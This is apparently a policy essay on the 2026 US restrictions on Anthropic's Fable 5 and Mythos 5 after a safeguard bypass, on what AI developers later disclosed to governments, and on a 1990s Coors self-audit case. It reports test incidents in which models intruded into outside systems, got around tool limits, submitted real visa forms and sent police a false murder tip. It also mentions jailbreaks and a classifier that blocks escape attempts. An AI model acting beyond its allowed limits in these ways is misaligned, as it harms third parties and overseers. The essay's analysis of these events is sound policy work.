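Lawyers had further reasons to be surprised. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or source code. Customers use Fable 5 by sending requests to Anthropic's computers over the internet, without receiving a copy, and BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on country-specific rules, although it accepted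 that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. On the same day OpenAI announced that it was limiting its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

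The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter:

- Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
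- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if "circumstances change". The second condition does not depend on Anthropic's conduct, so the restrictions could return even if the company kept every commitment.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic also trained a new classifier for the model's safeguards. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but the model now refuses harmless programming requests more often. In a public statement quoted in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Lutnick described two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June executive order had stated that it imposed no approval requirement.

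### The government's account

Lutnick justified the order by saying that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor could not identify the organisation involved or establish how the White House had learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

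Officials also blamed the way Anthropic behaved on the Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response was reckless. A source in the Axios account said none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

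Kessler gave the fullest account of the order under questioning by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. The prepared testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) does not mention Anthropic. It presents tougher enforcement as an achievement, including a rise in BIS's total monetary penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had led to the order, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said the job belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

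This appears to conflict with Anthropic's report two weeks earlier that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since CAISI might have thought highly of the safeguards and still judged the underlying model too dangerous to spread, and Anthropic's summary may leave out reservations. The department has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

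### Anthropic's account

Anthropic argued that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor flaw. On 12 June it said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, simple and previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two weeks of testing, it reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

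Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result, but others shared its view. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders ordinarily need. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

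A source close to the company also denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, and said officials gave no details when they demanded that it take the model down. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those criteria.

The technical disagreement is partly about what to measure. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced, which was little that other models could not do. Officials could reasonably care more about what the model could do without its safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that Fable 5 might be too dangerous for the public if its safeguards were easy to get around, because Anthropic had judged the unprotected model too dangerous. AISI's progress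 towards a universal jailbreak gives this concern some support.

That argument would justify examining the safeguards closely, but it does less to explain the timing. Officials had known about the model's abilities and planned release for some time. The new information on 11 June was that one safeguard had a gap, and Anthropic had told everyone to expect gaps. The case for giving the company only 90 minutes looks weak unless officials held undisclosed intelligence about foreign access.

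### Whether the government punished cooperation

The evidence that cooperation failed to protect Anthropic is stronger than the evidence that it led to the order. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in a released product. Their report would have alarmed the White House at least as much if Anthropic had never given government testers access to the model, and perhaps more, since testing had presumably strengthened the safeguards. Nobody has claimed that Anthropic reported the flaw itself, or that officials used AISI's findings against the company.

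The difference affects what other developers should conclude. Take the previous section's condition for disclosure, r + qS < pD, and suppose there is also a chance t that an outsider's report leads to the same sanction, costing S, whether or not the developer has cooperated. This adds tS to both sides:

r + qS + tS < pD + tS.

The extra term cancels, so the developer is worse off on average but has no new reason to keep quiet. If it had counted on cooperation to reduce t, however, it loses that expected benefit. After weeks of testing and several notices of the release date, Anthropic should have been given at least a longer conversation, and a developer that joined voluntary review for such protection would now value the review less.

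The best evidence that the government punished a disclosure is a Washington Post story, and it is thin. If its anonymous sources are right, Anthropic's disclosure of its list of Glasswing partners angered officials weeks before Amazon called, and Amazon's report was the last straw. But officials seem to have resented the access Anthropic had already given the South Korean company, rather than the disclosure itself, and the story does not establish whether they would have found out without being told. The paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

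Retaliation for the contract dispute is another possible explanation. The February designation shows that the administration was willing to use national-security powers against Anthropic after a disagreement over terms of use. Just Security noted that the company's treatment led some observers to suspect deliberate targeting. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

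The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, which is some evidence against a private vendetta. An official had told Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration before release. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order after its launch. That difference could reflect hostility towards Anthropic, or it could equally reflect what both sides had learned by 26 June.

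If Sacks's version is accurate, the government punished a company that had cooperated until the decisive moment and then refused. If the Anthropic source's version is accurate, officials punished the company for hesitating over a demand it had no fair chance to assess. The House members asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the facts and an opportunity to fix the problem. Under either version, the restrictions ended because Anthropic cooperated more, so other developers could also have learned that giving way quickly is in their interest.

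### What a developer could have foreseen

Parts of the sanction were predictable. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks. It had also warned publicly for two months that models of this class were dangerous if misused, and the White House had already objected to wider access on security grounds.

Some observers had also predicted that the voluntary framework would become compulsory in practice. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes an early reaction that the executive order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had made a similar forecast said that the order against Fable 5 and the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 had proved it right. A careful developer could therefore have expected the government to intervene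 against some model of this kind at some point in 2026.

Anthropic could not have predicted which legal power the government would use or what sort of flaw would be serious enough to prompt an order. Nobody had used the emerging-technology power in this way, and the bureau's published opinions suggested that it would not be. The government had published no standard for seriousness, and the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. As Anthropic describes it, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first of these.

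The timing was also hard to foresee because officials had raised no objection before the release. CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so Anthropic had some reason to think that the officials who could restrict the model knew what the testers knew. It had even less reason to expect a ban that covered its own staff, or one it could obey only by cutting off American customers too. Once the ban was in place, there were no published criteria for getting it lifted.

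Kessler told Congress to expect public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, saying "I think that's going to happen" when asked about them (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). When Representative Keith Self asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

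Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the path in the June order. That threat makes staying silent riskier, but it encourages cooperation only if developers that come forward can expect better treatment. The only developer subjected to those tools so far had been testing its models with the government for nearly two years.

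## What AI developers shared with governments after June 2026

The June order might have led developers to withdraw because they trusted officials less, or to comply because they feared them more. Over the following months, the US government, which had just shown that it could take a model off the market, obtained new promises of access from the leading companies. The UK's AISI, which has no power to punish anyone, reportedly did not get access to several new models. Developers were evidently not just avoiding governments that could hurt them.

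### Concessions to the US government

On 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials would get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers.
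- Anthropic would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it built in response, and give them its threat-intelligence reports before publication.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with officials and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

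Some of this might have happened without the sanction, since Anthropic was already testing models with the government and said it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks while they developed the approach in the June executive order. But the company made the commitments on the day it got its models back, and the government had reserved the right to take them away again. This is the clearest case in these months of a developer offering more under pressure.

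The commitments are hard to check from outside. Anthropic gave no minimum period for early access and no deadline for notifying officials, and its scale for judging the severity of a jailbreak was still a draft. It also asked for strong regulation with the same rules for every frontier developer. Such regulation would give Anthropic more certainty and bind its competitors.

In late June, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it agreed to a White House request to limit the model to a small group of partners. A source told CNN that the company and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). In its launch post of 26 June, OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities and had told them which partners were taking part (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration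 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The administration denies that it approves releases. "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies," a White House official said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026). That may be legally correct, since OpenAI was answering a request. But OpenAI executives told reporters at the time that the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The company was therefore volunteering for a process without settled terms, two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models.

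The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It probably did, but a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic. The order may have persuaded OpenAI to accept a restricted launch, but it cannot have prompted the briefings.

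Officials then began to influence which customers got access to models, as well as when models were released. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme for its cybersecurity model. The White House again described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed. If the sources are right, officials were routinely getting the kind of information that had angered them in the spring, when Anthropic showed them its list of Glasswing partners.

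### Terms that outsiders could not read

On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft of the voluntary framework. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only potential participants would know the details, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the contents leaked. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the government would review only "closed" models, which their developers keep under tight control. Meta and Nvidia, which were developing open models, would therefore have had less at stake in the terms than OpenAI or Anthropic.

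The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal for AISI.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a future sanction is unexpected. A company that has read the framework may know exactly what would get its model restricted, while its competitors, its customers and researchers would see only the restriction. A smaller developer that was not at the meeting would have to guess the rules from how officials treat the companies that attended.

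In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact called the Joint Commitment. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October, referred in a statement to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers, which may be the same agreement. The task force expected companies to "honor their obligations", although the Joint Commitment had begun as a voluntary pact.

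In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior officials from CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This is consistent with the Associated Press report in November, based on two former officials, that CAISSI staff answered informally to a White House office. The people cited in these reports are all anonymous.

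Reuters also relayed a senior Commerce official's account that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, in about April. If so, White House officials were already helping to run the centre when Anthropic submitted Fable 5 for testing, and there may already have been a risk that test results would reach the people who decide policy.

Critics told the Associated Press that political officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

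### The models AISI did not receive

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test it first, although comparable American organisations had. According to TNW's article on the report (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*), this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

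Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic "declined to submit" the model, which implies that AISI asked for it, whereas TNW wrote only that Anthropic did not provide it. Anthropic gave no public explanation. When ITPro asked the UK Cabinet Office about the story for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson did not deny it, but replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release only the previous week.

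OpenAI then appeared to follow Anthropic. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Neither company responded to Kelly (2026), who wrote *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

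The evidence for the request is stronger than the evidence for its effects. A senior US official defended the request to Politico, saying it had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The claim that the companies complied rests on press reports, and Kelly leaves open whether AISI received the models later. A delay of a few weeks would be much less serious than a permanent loss of access, but AISI would still lose the chance to find faults before customers did.

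### Why AISI may have lost access

The companies had more to fear from Washington than from AISI, which could do little worse than embarrass them in a report. The June order's ban on foreign nationals would have covered AISI's British testers unless the Commerce Department made an exception, and Lutnick could reimpose the ban. Out of caution, Anthropic might have kept the next Mythos model from foreign officials without being ordered to.

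The companies' decisions in early September fit this explanation. The government had sanctioned Anthropic but not OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly withheld its model, while OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra. But this compares only one decision by each company, and the models had different safeguards and customers. Within three weeks OpenAI was reportedly holding models back too, although it had never received an export-control order.

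The White House request explains the late-September models more directly. It might also explain Mythos 5.1 if the policy covered every new frontier model. AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra need not contradict that, because the policy may only require American testers to go first. Anthropic's dealings with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also fit such a rule. TNW reported that ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. However, nobody has published evidence that the White House made a request about Mythos 5.1.

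Even when officials asked developers to share something, fear of sanctions may have contributed to their compliance. A company can more easily refuse a request from a government that has never acted on its threats. In June, one company had learned from an order, and another from a request, how this government might treat a new model. By September, neither could treat a request as a mere preference. Only a refusal would make it possible to tell whether developers complied because they were asked or because they feared sanctions, and no refusal is on the public record.

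Incidents during cybersecurity testing may be another explanation. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The report followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests built by another evaluator. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. If that pause lasted through August, it would have covered the period when AISI would normally have examined Mythos 5.1.

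No source connects the pause to AISI's loss of access, though, and the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get the model, which counts against a connection. Anthropic might have trusted those organisations' test environments more, or resumed work with them sooner. It is also conceivable that AISI's publicity annoyed Anthropic, but AISI had reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents too, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

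The White House request is therefore the best-supported explanation for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. The reason for Mythos 5.1 is unknown. AISI might have lost its early access even without the June order. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by TNW, expects more such cases because he thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. American officials who think this way would want to see new models first even if Commerce had never sanctioned Anthropic.

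Whatever the reason, the change probably made testing worse. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If developers give only the US government what they used to give both, the total amount of disclosure might look about the same while fewer experts examine each model.

### The incidents Anthropic reported itself

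Developers also disclosed what their models had done during testing. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had compromised other organisations' infrastructure. An incident at OpenAI prompted the review, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that the wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity and that the company had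 notified everyone affected.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

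One model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but went to the real one when the copy failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

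The case that drew the most anger involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came across a page about an unsolved murder and wrote in the page's tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system treated the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

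| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions during cybersecurity tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| A fourth intrusion | January | August | 9 September |
| 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes them as criticising the company for taking two months to report it, but detecting the tip late is a different failing from reporting it late. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which fits the task force's statement that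 Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to report it.

Only those nine days could reflect reluctance to disclose, but Anthropic may equally have needed the time to investigate. The 72 days show how poorly Anthropic was monitoring its tests. The police had good reason to object to both delays, since a false lead could have wasted detectives' time or hurt the victim's family at any point during them. The earliest visa application went unreported for even longer, from May until Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October.

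In one respect this disclosure is strong evidence against a general chilling effect. In the worked model above, a developer that distrusts officials first stops reporting faults that officials would probably never find. The murder tip was such a fault, since the police did not know they had it, and the State Department appears to have learned of the visa applications from Anthropic. The June commitments did not clearly require the company to report either one, because they concern jailbreaks and misuse by other people. Anthropic also searched far more of its records than it had in July, whereas a company afraid of what it might find would have searched less.

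Anthropic had other reasons to disclose the incidents. Its employees knew about them and could have leaked them. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes concealing known problems riskier. The September pact may have obliged it to report. Any of these reasons could have outweighed distrust of the government, so the company may have disclosed as much as it did despite the June order.

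### How the government received the October report

On the day Anthropic published its report, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. They said the process was "not optional" and that they would not tolerate late notification. They described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders did not make clear what penalties a company would face for failing to report.

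A few days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined NIST and the National Security Agency in issuing voluntary guidance on how to handle incidents during training. At that point the companies' duty had no stated penalty, and the reporting process was still being designed.

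Other developers could take this as a reason to confess or as a reason not to. Anthropic confessed and suffered no announced fine or restriction, which makes confession look safer than it did in June. But officials responded with a public rebuke and an accusation of fraud. They also used the report to justify a new duty for the whole industry, so one company's candour placed a burden on its competitors, similar to the ratchet effect described earlier.

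### Sorting the record

Developers could have responded to the June order in at least four ways, and something in these months fits each of them.

| Possible response | What fits it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Less disclosure | AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 and reportedly missed three later models | The White House request; the pause in outside testing |
| More disclosure under threat | Anthropic's June commitments; OpenAI's briefings and partner list for GPT-5.6 | Both companies were already working with officials |
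| Disclosure moved to another recipient | American organisations tested Mythos 5.1; US authorities were to test the September models first | Washington may have wanted priority regardless of the June order |
| Formal compliance with less candour | Anthropic left names and details out of its October report | The affected organisations asked it to, and details could expose their weaknesses |

The third description fits best because it accounts for both AISI's losses and Washington's gains. A developer that stops talking to AISI but keeps talking to CAISSI may be giving the US government what it wants in order to protect itself from that government, whereas one that stops talking to everyone is protecting itself from disclosure in general.

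The evidence for reduced candour is weak. Anthropic acknowledged that it was giving less detail than it otherwise would, and it briefed the White House and each agency involved, so officials may know much more than the public. The State Department and the Philadelphia police then supplied some of the missing details. A company complying only in form would probably leave gaps that outsiders couldn't notice.

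### Why these months cannot settle the question

Measuring the effect of the June order would require comparing developers that knew about it with similar developers that did not. The second group does not exist, because the shutdown of Fable 5 was news around the world. Developers of open models fell outside the August review, but they make a poor comparison because their businesses are different and, once they have released a model's weights, they cannot withdraw it as Anthropic did.

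Comparing the same developers before and after June is not much better. Cooperation was already growing, with three more developers signing testing agreements in May, and so was the threat of government action. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the May announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. The secret framework, the September pact, a wave of incidents and a new task force all came after June, while the models were becoming more capable. Any of these could have changed what companies disclosed.

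The number of reports is also a poor measure of willingness to report, because it depends on how many faults a developer finds. If a company finds 10 faults in the spring and reports eight, then searches harder in the autumn, finds 40 and reports 16, its reports double but the share it discloses falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Anthropic's searches grew more than three-thousandfold between July and September, so it could have published more reports even if it had become much less candid.

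A fall in Anthropic's incident reports in 2027 could be mistaken for a chilling effect. After the October incidents, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It had already built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If these measures work, Anthropic will have fewer incidents to report, even if it is just as willing to report them.

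Only the developers know how many faults they found but did not report. An outside auditor with access to a company's internal logs could compare the faults its staff recorded with those it reported, and measure how long it took to report them. METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to find a fourth intrusion that its own search had missed, so this kind of access can at least uncover faults. Measuring the effect of the June order would also require logs from before the order, and logs from companies that have published much less than Anthropic.

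## Coors and the American rules on environmental self-audits

Environmental regulators have dealt with self-reporting firms for much longer than AI officials have, and researchers have tracked what many of those firms did after reporting. In the 1990s, American businesses often cited the case of the Coors Brewing Company of Golden, Colorado, which measured its own air pollution, reported the results to the authorities, and received a penalty of more than $1 million.

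Brewing releases volatile organic compounds (VOCs), vapours that contribute to smog. In 1983 the California Air Resources Board estimated that the state's breweries released 42.3 tons a year while making 20.7 million barrels of beer, and in 1985 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the emissions from fermentation negligible. Scientists at Coors suspected that the official figures were too low. According to Volokh, in *Carrots over sticks*, the company spent 18 months and $1.5 million on a study completed in 1992. The study found that beer spilled during brewing, packaging and disposal gave off large amounts of vapour. Coors made about 20 million barrels a year and was releasing 650 to 750 tons of VOCs, about 17 times what the Californian estimate implied for that much beer.

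In July 1993 the Colorado Department of Health ordered Coors to pay a civil penalty of $1.05 million, the largest the state had ever imposed for air pollution, plus whatever the company had saved by not complying earlier. Of the 189 violations listed in the order, 100 were failures to notify the state of emissions, 56 concerned permits, and 33 concerned the VOCs themselves. In February 1994 the two sides settled for a $100,000 penalty and $137,000 for the savings. Coors also gave up allowances to emit 70 tons of VOCs and agreed to reduce its emissions. Volokh, who argued for legal protection of self-audits, and Creighton (1996), who opposed it in *Colorado's Environmental Audit Privilege Statute*, give the same settlement figures.

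The information was useful outside Colorado. The EPA later used Air Pollution Testing, Inc.'s *Volatile Organic Compound Emissions Source Test Report for Coors Brewing Company* (1993) as a reference for its official emission factors, the standard figures for estimating how much an industrial process pollutes. Coors's competitors had presumably been releasing the same vapours. Reason's *Tastes Great! More Polluting!* reported that no major American brewer's permits covered them.

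### Whether Coors could have expected a fine

Neither the EPA nor Colorado had promised Coors leniency. In 1986 the EPA adopted a policy of not routinely requesting companies' audit reports, but it refused to promise lighter enforcement in return for auditing. There were also signs that Colorado punished firms that confessed. *Pollution Absolution*, an article in the Denver newspaper Westword, traces the bill that followed the Coors case to 1989, when small and medium-sized businesses complained that the health department was fining them after they had voluntarily admitted to breaking the law. A Coors spokesman told the paper that the company had supported the bill from the start. Coors therefore had reason to know, before it began its study, that a firm could be fined for what it reported.

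The size of the penalty was harder to predict, and so was the department's decision to penalise Coors for not reporting the emissions. According to Volokh, neither the company nor the department had known about them before the audit. But the case is better evidence of harsh treatment of self-reporting firms than of a broken promise.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the report was voluntary. Creighton records that Coors claimed it had no duty to report the violation and that the department maintained it did. If the department was right, Coors had to report the violation once the study found it, so it could lawfully have avoided the penalty only by not doing the study. The case would then be an example of the problem Pfaff and Sanchirico modelled, in which a firm prefers not to look for its own violations.

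### Whether other firms drew back

Coors warned that fines like this one would discourage other companies from auditing themselves. In a survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, cited by Reason, more than 45 per cent of the companies that audited said they did not want to expand their programmes for fear that the information could be used against them. The Independence Institute's *Environmental Audits*, a 1998 paper from a Colorado think tank that supported the state's audit law, adds that 20 per cent of companies that did not audit gave this fear as a reason. About 10 per cent of those that did audit said the government had used an audit report against them.

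These answers are weak evidence of a chilling effect. The survey appeared in 1995, while industry was lobbying for protection, so companies had a motive to emphasise their fears. It also asked them what influenced their decisions instead of comparing how much they audited before and after a sanction. And 96 per cent of respondents said they audited partly to find and correct problems before an inspector did, so fear of enforcement was evidently a reason to audit as well as to limit what an audit produced.

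In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a more direct measure of behaviour, based on interviews with environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities in more than 30 states. All the facilities reported to a federal register of toxic releases and held at least one major environmental permit. Stoner and Miller (1999) report in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* that the share of facilities that audited had risen in each of three groups of states over the four years before the survey, a period that began soon after the Coors fine.

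| Facilities in states with | Auditing four years earlier | Auditing at the time of the survey | Auditors that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| An audit policy but no such law | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

If the Coors fine discouraged manufacturers from auditing, the effect was too small or too local to stop this growth. The survey cannot rule out a local effect, because nobody separately compared Colorado firms before and after July 1993. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway, because companies had less than a year to react to the fine before Colorado passed a law protecting firms that disclosed violations.

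Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the state laws and had helped to fund the survey, although it did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. The survey was also limited because only 41 per cent of the facilities approached took part, and managers had to remember what their facilities had been doing four years earlier. The disclosure question was whether a facility had ever reported a violation found in an audit, so the answers included reports from before the state laws existed, which would make any effect of the laws harder to detect.

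### Privilege and immunity in the states

Oregon passed the first audit law in 1993, and by October 1997 about 24 states had one. The laws offered two kinds of protection. A privilege stops officials and opponents in court from obtaining an audit report or using it as evidence. An immunity protects the firm from penalties for violations it discloses. A firm with only a privilege may still be penalised if officials prove the violation some other way, while a firm with only immunity may have its audit report used against it in a neighbour's lawsuit.

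Colorado's 1994 law provided both, and Creighton describes it as the first to grant immunity for voluntary disclosures. Volokh calls the Coors case the catalyst for the law. The case probably helped it pass, but earlier versions of the bill had passed the state senate in 1989 and the state house in 1992, before Coors was fined. The sponsor withdrew the 1992 bill after the governor threatened to veto it.

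To receive immunity in Colorado, a firm had to meet four conditions:

- It disclosed the violation promptly after learning of it.
- It had found the violation through a voluntary self-evaluation.
- It began appropriate efforts to comply, pursued them diligently and corrected the violation within two years.
- It cooperated with the state's investigation.

The firm was then immune from civil and administrative penalties and from criminal penalties for negligence. A firm with a pattern of serious violations over the previous three years could not qualify. The privilege did not cover information that the law already required a firm to collect or report. A judge could also set the privilege aside if the firm had not corrected the problem, had prepared the audit to hide evidence from an investigation, or had found a clear and impending danger outside its property.

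Creighton mainly criticizes the law for presuming that a disclosure was voluntary. Officials who disagreed had to persuade a state commission before they could impose a penalty, which would take time and money. Some other terms were vague, including "appropriate effort" and the "compelling circumstances" in which a judge could admit an audit report. This vagueness left a cautious firm uncertain despite the statute.

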